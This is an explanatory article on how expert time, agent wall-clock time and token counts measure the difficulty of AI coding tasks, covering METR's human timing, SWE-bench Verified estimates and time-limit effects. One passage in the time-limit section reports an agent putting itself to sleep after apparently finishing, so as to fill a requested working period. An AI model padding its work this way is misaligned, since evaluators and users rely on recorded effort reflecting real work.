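# Expert hours, agent time and tokens as measures of how hard an AI coding task is

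## What do expert hours, agent time and tokens each measure?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. The model reads some files, issues a command, reads the result, edits the code and repeats until it stops or hits a limit. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, manages how much of the history the model sees at each step, and records the session. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

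A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Marking is usually automatic for code because a program can run tests on the files the agent edited. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, contains 500 real issues from public Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so careful evaluators make several runs. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass.

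Benchmark authors increasingly publish three measures of effort alongside the pass rate. Expert time is how long a suitably skilled person needs for the task without AI help. Wall-clock time is how long the agent's run lasts, including waiting. The token count is the amount of text the model reads and writes. A token is a fragment of text, on average about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Expert time stays the same whichever agent attempts the task, while wall-clock time and token count change from one run to the next.

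### One bug fix, recorded in full

Suppose an online shop refunds the wrong amount whenever a customer has used two discount codes. A developer who knows the programming language but has never seen the shop's code needs 45 minutes to find the cause, fix it and check the fix. An agent gets the same bug report and a copy of the code, and its run produces the following record.

| Entry | Value | Price |
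|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 45 minutes | |
| Wall-clock time | 12 minutes | |
| Input tokens (text the model reads for the first time) | 150,000 | $0.60 |
| Cached tokens (text it reads again at a discount) | 2,000,000 | $0.40 |
| Output tokens (text it writes) | 25,000 | $0.50 |
| All tokens | 2,175,000 | $1.50 |
| Tests | pass | |

The prices are Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing new text in the cache costs $5 per million tokens instead of $4, so the actual bill could be up to fifteen cents higher. Cached tokens far outnumber the others because the harness resends the accumulated conversation to the model at every step.

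An ordinary run lasts minutes and uses millions of tokens. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) covers 1,755 runs by nine combinations of model and harness. Mean session length ranged from 7.7 to 18.0 minutes, and the runs used 8.13 billion tokens in total, or about 4.6 million each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers coding and other work, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

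The 45 minutes alone indicate roughly how big the job is for a person, but not whether any agent can do it. The figure also depends on whom the evaluators timed, or whether they timed anyone at all.

From the 12 minutes alone, a reader would know only how long a user waits. Part of that time went on running the shop's tests and part on waiting for the model provider's servers, so dividing the expert's 45 minutes by 12 doesn't show that the agent works nearly four times as fast. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a benchmark of app development, treats wall-clock time as comparable only within one test environment, because hardware and the load on the build server both alter it. It also warns that an agent that fails early can look fast. Unless the result is reported too, a reader can't tell whether the agent completed the task in 12 minutes or gave up.

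The token total is equivalent to about 1.6 million words, but 92% of it is re-reading, and the agent wrote only about 19,000 words. The total doesn't determine the bill either, because the bill also depends on caching. Without any caching, the same run would have cost $9.10. Comparing totals between companies is also risky. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) notes that providers split text into tokens differently and count the model's reasoning differently, so its counters describe recorded use, not a normalized amount of computation.

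The price alone shows only what this run cost at one set of rates. At the rates on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page ($8, $0.20 and $40 per million), the same token counts would cost $2.60 for the same bug and the same work. The "pass" alone shows that the edited code satisfied the tests once, but not whether the bug was a misspelt variable name or a fault spread over thirty files.

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that benchmarks of token efficiency publish at least this record for every task, along with the number of turns, the retries and the rule for excluding failed runs. The aim is to avoid reporting false savings, since an agent that gave up early would appear efficient if the record left out whether it passed.

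### Why a pass rate needs effort figures beside it

A pass rate describes how one agent did on one set of tasks under one set of rules. If an agent scores 50% on a benchmark of five-minute fixes and 50% on a benchmark of jobs that take an expert a full day, the second result is much more impressive, but only the expert times show this. A low pass rate can come from hard tasks or a weak agent, but also from tight limits or faulty tests. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many runs, the task is most likely broken. One kind of fault found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is tests that check for a script at a particular location the instructions never mention.

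Developers' announcements often report benchmark scores without any of these measures. Anthropic's table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, but gives no human times, run times or token counts. FrontierCode may have longer tasks or stricter tests, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages.

Expert time gives a scale of difficulty that does not depend on the agents being tested, and putting tasks on such a scale is called calibrating the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, includes experts' estimates of how long each issue would take a professional developer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 500 issues are estimated to take more than four hours. According to Anthropic, leading models went from 40% to more than 80% on the benchmark within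 a year. That improvement was almost entirely on tasks of four hours or less, so it is little evidence of how well models can do work that takes weeks.

An agent's time and token use matter because a pass rate holds only for the budget and rules under which evaluators obtained it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens a run increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark that evaluators already run with generous limits, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Letting the models submit more than once raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 14.4 points over the first submission. A SWE-Bench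 Pro result published with the token budget but not the number of permitted submissions therefore omits the more important of the two.

Budgets can also be far out of proportion to the tasks. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr of the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. The benchmark's author estimates that a person would need a few hours for each task, or hundreds of dollars of labor, while agents spend at most a few dollars a run. The post predicts that recent models would do much better, and possibly saturate the benchmark, if they could spend as much as the human labor would cost. This prediction was untested when the post appeared, and making it required both the human time estimates and the agents' spending.

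### Task demand, agent efficiency and cost

Readers use effort figures to judge how demanding a task is, how efficient an agent is, and what the work costs. They often rely on one number for all three, but no single number can measure them all.

A measure of how demanding a task is should not depend on who attempts it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it requires, and explicitly treats this as a property of the task and its environment, not of the system attempting it. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because an agent's log shows the steps the agent took, including detours, and not the steps the task required. Expert time is the usual substitute. It is also biased, since work that is slow for people may be quick for a machine, but it stays the same when the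 agent changes.

The number of tokens used on a task depends on which agent attempts it. Bai and colleagues ran eight models through SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, four times per task. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the heavy users were not simply attempting harder problems. All eight models date from 2025 and have newer successors, but this conclusion does not depend on which models were tested, because they all attempted the same tasks.

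The harness alone can produce such a difference. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the model Qwen 3.6 Plus in several harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. With the harness Goose, it solved 48% of them and used 28,142 tokens per solved task, counting failed runs. With OpenCode, it solved 50%, or one more task, and used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many. The size of that ratio is somewhat suspect, because Goose's figure works out to roughly 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 for each of the 18 turns in an average run. That is very little for a harness that has to keep resending the model's earlier steps. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, but they list differences in token accounting among its likely causes. Accounting probably explains some of the gap, but the pass rates alone would not have revealed any difference in token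 use.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compares different specifications of coding tasks and concludes that a more careful specification substantially lowers token use for some tasks. Using more tokens does not necessarily produce better work. Across the nine combinations in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, token cost per task had no detectable relation to average score (correlation −0.20, p = 0.60).

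The cost of a working fix depends on prices and on how often the agent fails. If each run costs $1.50 and the agent in the invented example passes three out of four, its owner pays $6 for three working fixes, or $2 per fix. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a screen and keyboard, recommends publishing dollars per attempt and dollars per verified success together with the price schedule. The price schedule matters because prices can change. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1 and charges $8 for Fable 5.2. An agent that used the same number of tokens after the switch would cost less to run, but it would be no more efficient and the tasks would be no easier.

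METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of ability, offers a notation that separates these quantities. A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and H(x) is the score a person reaches, where x may be money, time or tokens. An ordinary benchmark result is A(x) for a fixed x. To measure efficiency, one instead fixes a target score s and finds the smallest spending that reaches it, A⁻¹(s). The equivalent for a person, H⁻¹(s), is the human effort the task demands. The ratio H⁻¹(s) / A⁻¹(s) is how many times as much the person spends as the agent for the same result, provided both are in the same unit.

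If the target for the refund bug is "the tests pass" and the developer earns $100 an hour, the developer's 45 minutes cost $75. That is 50 times the agent's $1.50 for one successful run, or 37.5 times its $2 per fix with failures included. In time, the ratio is 3.75, since the agent takes 12 minutes. All three ratios are valid, but "the agent is 50 times better" doesn't specify what is being compared. One run is also only one point on the agent's curve of score against spending. METR's view is that a plain score is enough where the curve is nearly flat, but that the metric has to account for spending where more spending keeps raising the score.

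### A proposal to publish all of it

METR's time-horizon chart shows how long a task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. In a LessWrong discussion where readers complained about the chart's wide error bars, one participant proposed a rule for the whole field. Benchmark makers would time people on every task, or at least on a statistically significant sample, and publish how long those people took, how skilled they were and what the market pays for their time. Anyone who tested a model would publish what it cost to run and how much clock time it took.

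The reason was statistical. With those figures, researchers could calculate a time horizon from almost any benchmark and pool dozens of benchmarks in one analysis. That would shrink the error bars and let the trend line continue after agents had exhausted METR's own tasks, which the participant expected to happen soon. The list includes dollars but not tokens. That seems right for comparing providers, but without token counts a reader can't recalculate a cost when prices change.

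Pooling would work only if every benchmark timed similar people under similar conditions, so that 45 minutes meant the same thing in each. The proposal's request for details about the people timed only partly meets that need. The two halves of the rule also differ greatly in cost. Anyone who runs an agent already has its spending and clock time in the logs, so publishing them costs almost nothing. To collect human times for fifty tasks of 32 hours each, with two people on every task, a benchmark maker would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work.

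## How is expert time measured, and how far can it be trusted?

Timing people is expensive, so many published expert times are estimates. A benchmark maker can pay people to do the task and time them, ask developers to read the task and choose a time range, or ask the task's author or a language model for an estimate. The table shows what each method would cost for the refund bug, with labor at $100 an hour and the language model at the Claude Opus 5.5 rates used earlier. The amounts of work are invented.

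| Method | Work for the refund bug | Price | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing people | Four developers fix it, 45 minutes each | $300 | Only successful people leave a time, and they may not know the code |
| Choosing a range | Three developers study the report and the fix, 10 minutes each | $50 | The ranges are wide, and readers overlook the time it takes to find one's way around |
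| Author's estimate | The author thinks about it for five minutes | $8 | One person's guess, with nothing to check it against |
| Language model's estimate | The model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 | $0.06 | A guess that may be wrong in the same direction for every task |

For an eight-hour task, four timings would cost $3,200, while the other prices would hardly change.

### How METR times people

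*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, describes its timing procedure in detail. It uses 170 tasks from three sets. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems. The remaining 66, called SWAA, are tasks that take seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to have a password in it.

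For HCAST, METR hired outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally got the same instructions and tools, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. METR paid them a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than others on the same task. It recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating, and it discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. A program scored each attempt, which counted as a success only if it reached a target score.

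The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. HCAST and RE-Bench account for 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded, and the very short tasks account for another 249, of which 236 succeeded. At $100 an hour, 2,529 hours would cost about $253,000. That is broadly in line with what METR researcher David Rein recalled in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He said the HCAST timings alone cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more.

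The other two sets had different rules. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for agents. The eight-hour figure is therefore a limit METR chose in advance rather than a measurement of how long the tasks take. These people could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. For the very short tasks, METR timed its own employees with a purpose-built web page, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing and some of these tasks take less than two seconds.

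When several people succeed at a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. Suppose three developers fix the refund bug in 25, 45 and 81 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 25 × 45 × 81, so the expert time is 45 minutes, while the ordinary mean is 50. If the slowest developer had taken 405 minutes, the geometric mean would have risen to 77 minutes and the ordinary mean to 158. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on one task tend to differ by multiples, with a few very slow attempts, and because it predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary mean did.

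Each average is based on only a few people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that there are typically about four attempts per task, including failures. How much error this leaves depends on how widely people differ. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every task time by some factor multiplies the horizons by the same factor, so the spread must also be a factor of about 2.3.

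If one successful attempt took 45 minutes, the range of one standard error either way is roughly 20 to 104 minutes. With four successful attempts, the uncertainty factor falls from 2.3 to its square root, about 1.5, and the range narrows to roughly 30 to 68 minutes. These ranges assume that people's deviations are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale. METR's original analysis treats each task's time as exactly known.

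METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overall, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. A "10-minute" task may therefore involve five minutes or less of problem-solving.

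### People who fail leave no time

METR leaves failed attempts out of the average, and nearly half of all attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed. One reason is that METR would need many more than four people to work out how the chance of success on a single task grows with time. Kwa and colleagues also argue that many failures reveal little about the task, because some people lacked the right expertise and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

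The pay scheme made this worse. Because of the success bonus, someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or by quitting and moving on to an easier one. When METR measured its contractors the way it measures agents, their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was about 1.5 hours. One might expect about eight hours, since they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low and blame the incentives.

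Dropping the failures also introduces an error, because it shortens the recorded time of hard tasks. Suppose ten people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Four finish, in three, four, five and six hours, and the other six run out of time. The benchmark lists the geometric mean of the successes, 4.4 hours, even though more than half of the people needed over eight hours. This error does not occur on an easy task that all ten people finish.

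Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They have less confidence in the times for many of the longer tasks, where fewer than half of the people succeeded, and expect that those times may be too short. ErnestScribbler estimates that accounting for the failures would raise the agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same post, ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias but couldn't test for it without more data from METR. If stronger people did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them.

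Rein mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, as a possible remedy. It would record an attempt abandoned after three hours as taking "more than three hours" instead of discarding it. The standard form assumes that people who quit are otherwise like people who carry on. METR's pay scheme undermines that assumption, because the people who quit were probably doing badly. The method would still be better than nothing on long tasks, if METR had enough attempts to use it.

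Including the time spent reading instructions makes short tasks look longer than they are, while excluding failed attempts makes long tasks look shorter. The real gap between a "10-minute" task and an "8-hour" task is therefore probably wider than the measured 48-fold. If half of the ten minutes went on reading instructions and the longer task really takes 12 hours, the gap is 144-fold.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, also objected that timing only people who can do a task leaves out the years of study needed to learn it. Someone who can solve an easy differential equation may take about as long as most people take to multiply two two-digit numbers, so the two tasks look equally hard. Rein accepted the point but regarded it as part of the design. Other benchmarks already test for rare expertise, and models do well on them while failing at ordinary jobs. By timing people who already have the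 expertise, METR hopes to get closer to measuring how much successive action a task needs, though Rein called this an open area. Even perfectly measured expert time is therefore a poor guide to how rare or expensive the necessary skill is.

### Contractors and maintainers of the same code

Even among qualified people, the time a task takes depends on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real issues from one of METR's internal repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix the issues and asked outside contractors to fix them too. Maintainers then graded the work from 0 to 1, as if deciding whether to accept it. Times for both maintainers and contractors are available for four issues.

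| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 9-2 (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The exact ratios aren't very reliable, because there are only four and three of the maintainer times are a round five minutes. One minute more or less would change the ratio for issue 1 to 13.5 or 20. The contractor on issue 8 also submitted work that needed changes before it could be merged, so a full fix would have taken even longer than 113 minutes. But errors like these seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

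The gap comes mostly from what each person already knows. A maintainer may recognize a bug from an earlier one, knows which file to open, and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. The task description includes none of this, so the contractors had to work it out. Some also didn't know the project's tools, and one question that came up was "what is DVC?" (DVC is a tool for managing data). Issue 1, an error message about a missing folder, is a five-minute fix for someone who knows how that project makes its plots.

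Agents also start without this knowledge, and their success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 was among the quickest for maintainers, who added simple comments to ten files in under five minutes. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all from 2024) never completed it in about 30 runs. That would be strange for a five-minute task, but it's about what one would expect of these models if the task is rated at the contractor time of 93 minutes. Current agents would surely do better, but the human times don't depend on which models METR tested.

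METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need in their own job. METR's contractors are also likely more skilled than the average software engineer, which introduces some error in the other direction. Rein's example of a medium-length task is a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30 minutes.

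An agent that fixes the refund bug may therefore save less than 45 minutes at a company whose own developers know the shop's code. If those developers work five times as fast as an outsider, which is near the low end of METR's comparison, they would fix the bug in nine minutes.

### Choosing one of four ranges

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a human-validated subset of a larger collection of issues. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers annotated the issues, and three reviewed each one to check that its description was clear and its tests were sound. The annotators also estimated how long each fix would take by choosing one of four time ranges. Epoch AI gives the shares of tasks in the two shortest ranges and the number in the longest, so the figure for the third range can be found by subtraction.

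| Range | Share of the 500 issues |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | about 8% |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6% (three issues) |

Annotation takes little time because the annotators don't have to fix the issues. If each judgment took ten minutes, three judgments on all 500 issues would take 250 hours, about a tenth of the hours behind METR's 170 tasks. Annotators can also give a time for an issue that most developers would never manage to fix, so the method avoids the problem of failed attempts.

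Recording time in ranges loses precision. An analyst who needs a single number has to pick a point inside the range. The natural choice on a logarithmic scale is the geometric midpoint, which is 30 minutes for the second range and two hours for the third. Even when the annotator picks the right range, the true time can be half or double the midpoint. The top range has no upper end, so a five-hour repair and a three-week rewrite would get the same label. This hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, which has only three issues in the top range, but the same four ranges would be nearly useless for a benchmark of long projects.

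The annotators also estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with the times of METR's contractors and found that the annotators guessed too low, most of all on the easiest issues. That makes sense if getting to know the code takes a fairly fixed amount of time, since this would double or triple the time for a ten-minute fix but barely change the time for a four-hour one.

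The same task can thus have two quite different expert times, both correct. The refund bug takes an outsider 45 minutes. If a few hours with the shop's code made that person five times as fast, the fix would take 9 minutes, and SWE-bench Verified's annotators would put it under 15 minutes. Anyone who pooled the two benchmarks without correcting for this would treat the bug as at least three times harder in one than in the other. A single correction factor wouldn't be enough, because the annotators' error is larger for easy issues than for hard ones.

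### Estimates by authors and by language models

If no one has timed a task, its author or another expert can estimate how long it would take. Some of METR's figures are estimates of this kind. In the 2025 paper, 21 HCAST tasks had no usable timing, so the researchers set their times by hand. Rein believed that one task had only an estimate. It gives people a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and asks for two inputs with the same fingerprint. A person has to know the published attacks, choose a suitable one and adapt it. Someone who knows the attacks well might finish in an afternoon, while another good engineer might never finish, so it's hard to say what a typical time would be.

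Task authors have a reason to overestimate expert time, because a benchmark of 40-hour tasks is more impressive than one of 10-hour tasks, and so is an agent that passes it. They may also underestimate it by accident, because they already know the solution and can easily forget how long it takes to find. Without timed attempts, a reader can't tell which effect is larger for a given task.

Estimators can limit both errors by starting from something they have observed. For those 21 tasks, METR's researchers looked at how long people had taken on similar tasks under the full protocol, and at how long quality-assurance runs had taken. In a quality-assurance run, someone works through a task to check that it's possible, but doesn't follow the strict timing rules. Estimates still need revising. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026 the organization changed the human times of 26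 of the 155 tasks it had kept from the earlier suite, or about one in six.

A language model can estimate expert time for a few cents per task. The benchmark maker describes the task and an imaginary person to the model, and asks how long that person would need. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses times estimated this way for the WeirdML machine-learning tasks. Its imaginary person is a median AI researcher working without AI help, a different standard from METR's timed professionals, some of whom could use AI tools on RE-Bench. *WeirdML Time Horizons* warns that differences like this could shift the absolute results.

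One advantage of language-model estimates is that a benchmark maker can describe the same person for every task, while a timing project has to use whoever is available. But no median researcher has done the tasks, and asking the model ten times only shows how consistent its estimates are. If the model overestimates how fast people debug, all ten estimates will be too low. It might also underestimate the time for work that is easy for models but slow for people, which would be a problem in a benchmark that tests models.

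Researchers can check a model's estimates of human time on tasks with known times and correct for the error. This should work reasonably well for tasks of up to an hour or two. Few tasks of several days have known times, and a correction that fits 30-minute tasks may not fit 30-hour ones.

### Few of the longest tasks have timed baselines

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which are eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. METR has timed people on only five of these long tasks, down from six, so the share with timed baselines fell from 43% to 16%.

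Shorter tasks are much more likely to have valid timings. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, and used an expert's estimate instead. These include the 26 long tasks without a timed baseline, so about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks, or one in five, have an expert's estimate, compared with more than four in five of the long ones.

Rein attributed the shortage to long tasks needing people with more specialized skills, who charge more and fail more often. Suppose METR wanted four successful times for each of the 31 tasks, half of all attempts failed, and every attempt lasted eight hours at $100 an hour. Eight attempts per task would cost $6,400, and the whole set $198,400, which is in the same range as Rein's upper guess for all of the original HCAST timings. This is a minimum, since many of the tasks take longer than eight hours. If every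 attempt took 40 hours, the total would be close to $1 million, and each attempt would take a contractor a full working week.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cautions against taking METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the suite has very few long tasks and relies on guessed human times for them. METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with that suite. Agents have since become more capable, so the most interesting results now depend on the tasks with the least reliable human times.

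METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, where readers can check whether a long task's time comes from people who did it or from an estimate.

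For an open-ended task, evaluators also have to decide what counts as finished before they can time anyone, because a developer can always make a program a little faster or a model a little more accurate. METR avoided this problem in RE-Bench by setting a fixed number of hours and comparing scores. That gives agents a fair target, but it doesn't measure how long a person needs to reach a given result.

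## How should an agent's time and tokens be recorded?

An agent's log records the running time and token count of every run, but each total combines very different things. Evaluators can make the totals more useful by splitting the time by activity, counting each type of token separately, and running every task more than once. They should also publish the settings that change the totals for the same task, such as time limits and the model's reasoning effort.

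### Three parts of wall-clock time

The agent that fixed the refund bug took 12 minutes. Suppose its log divides them like this:

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model generation | The model reads the conversation and writes 25,000 tokens, at 60 a second | 7 minutes |
| Tools and tests | The computer searches files, applies edits and runs the shop's tests | 4 minutes |
| Waiting | Requests queue at the provider, or the harness retries after an error | 1 minute |

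With the same bug, agent and commands, the run would have lasted 19 minutes if the provider's servers had generated 30 tokens a second, because the model would have needed 14 minutes to write the same text. At 120 tokens a second, the run would have lasted eight and a half minutes.

A time limit can turn a difference in speed into a difference in pass rate. With a limit of 15 minutes, the slowest of these runs fails and the other two pass. Statisticians call the failed run censored, because its logged time of 15 minutes is only a lower bound on the time the agent needed.

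Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, measured a similar split for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent finishes or hits a limit, so preparing the computer and marking the result don't count. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. The model and its harness took 75.7 seconds of that, the desktop took 12.7, and pauses the agent requested took 1.1.

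These parts affect one another. Aggarwal and colleagues also built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the desktop's share from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. The average run still rose to 99 seconds, although subtracting the time saved would give about 77. Screenshots now arrived before programs had finished redrawing. For example, after opening a Save As window, the agent got a picture without the window and requested another 5.8 seconds later.

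Running tests can take up most of a coding agent's time. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) recorded local computing and model time separately for five harnesses on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Agentless writes many candidate fixes and tests them, so with the model Qwen3-32B it averaged 728 seconds of local computing per issue, compared with an estimated 209 seconds of model time. With the same model, AutoCodeRover averaged 35 seconds of local computing and 106 seconds of model time. Faster model servers would therefore speed up AutoCodeRover much more than Agentless.

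### Assigning every model the same speed

Evaluators who want to compare agents rather than servers can replace the measured model time with a standard one. The correction in *cua-speedrun* assigns every model a rate of 100 tokens a second:

corrected time = environment time + generated tokens ÷ 100

Environment time is the time the desktop takes, including pauses the agent requests. Generated tokens include the model's reasoning. Correcting for generation speed reverses the order of two leading agents. Claude Opus 5 at low effort averaged 85.9 seconds per task, compared with 89.5 for Astra, but it generated 1,795 tokens to Astra's 1,579. If both generated tokens at the same speed, Astra would be faster.

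The corrected figures work better for ranking agents than for predicting how long a user will wait. Astra's corrected time is about 30 seconds (13.8 + 15.8), a third of the measured time. The formula leaves out the time the model takes to read its input, network delays and the harness's processing. It also depends on how each provider splits text into tokens, since the same text counts as fewer tokens when a provider's tokens are longer.

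SWE-Effi's correction does include reading time. Fan and colleagues fitted an equation to logs of about 515,000 calls to language models, using GPT-4o-mini's speed as the standard. Each call counts as 1.457 seconds, plus 0.000043 seconds per input token and 0.005 seconds per output token. If the refund run took 28 calls, the equation gives 41 seconds of fixed delay, 92 of reading and 125 of writing, or 4.3 minutes in total. The *cua-speedrun* rate gives almost the same model time, 4.2 minutes. The two results differ more on longer runs, because reading 10 million tokens adds seven minutes under SWE-Effi's equation and nothing under the *cua-speedrun* rate.

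### What happens without a time limit

Many benchmarks stop the agent after a fixed time, so the recorded times partly reflect that limit. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) removed the built-in time caps and budgets from 222 tasks in 18 benchmarks of coding, computer use, research and other work. A timer outside the agent's container started when the agent received the task and stopped when its session ended. In these October 2026 runs, the median time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

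Time measured this way is how long the agent chose to work, which is not necessarily how long the task needed. In a second experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each task asking the agent to work for a stated period. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5 times and Astra 12.1 times. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

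Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent put itself to sleep in 14 after it appeared to have finished, and it went back over earlier work in 74. Rechecking can be useful, but sleeping only adds to the recorded time. An evaluator who publishes running times should therefore also publish the exact instructions. Each agent made only one run per task and requested duration, so the results for single tasks are noisy, but the differences between the agents are far too large for this noise to explain.

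The timer also has to be independent of the agent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long its finished runs had taken. Its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the transcripts contained timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.4 without them.

Limits on the number of steps cause the same problem as limits on time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the August 2026 experiment on task descriptions, at first stopped the agent after 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of them succeeded. The original limit disproportionately affected runs with sparse descriptions, because they needed more turns. Counting the cut-off runs as failures would have made sparse descriptions seem to lower the agent's ability, when they mostly made it take longer.

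### Agents that work in parallel

Some harnesses let an agent start sub-agents that work at the same time. Suppose the refund bug takes one agent 2 minutes of planning, 8 minutes of searching four parts of the shop's code, and 2 minutes of repair. Four sub-agents could search the four parts at once in 2 minutes, so the run would last 6 minutes instead of 12, although the agents would still have worked for 12 minutes in total.

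Both numbers should be recorded. A user cares about the 6 minutes, but anyone estimating how much work the task took needs the 12. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off parallel processing in all five harnesses. That makes their comparison fairer, but their running times differ from what users of those harnesses would normally see.

### How tokens accumulate

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so most harnesses send it the whole conversation again at every step. Let s be the number of tokens in the first call, which contains the instructions and the task. Let a be the number each step adds, counting both what the model writes and what the tools return. The first call then contains s tokens, the second s + a, the third s + 2a, and the last of n calls s + (n − 1)a. Adding them up gives

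total input = s·n + a·n(n − 1)/2

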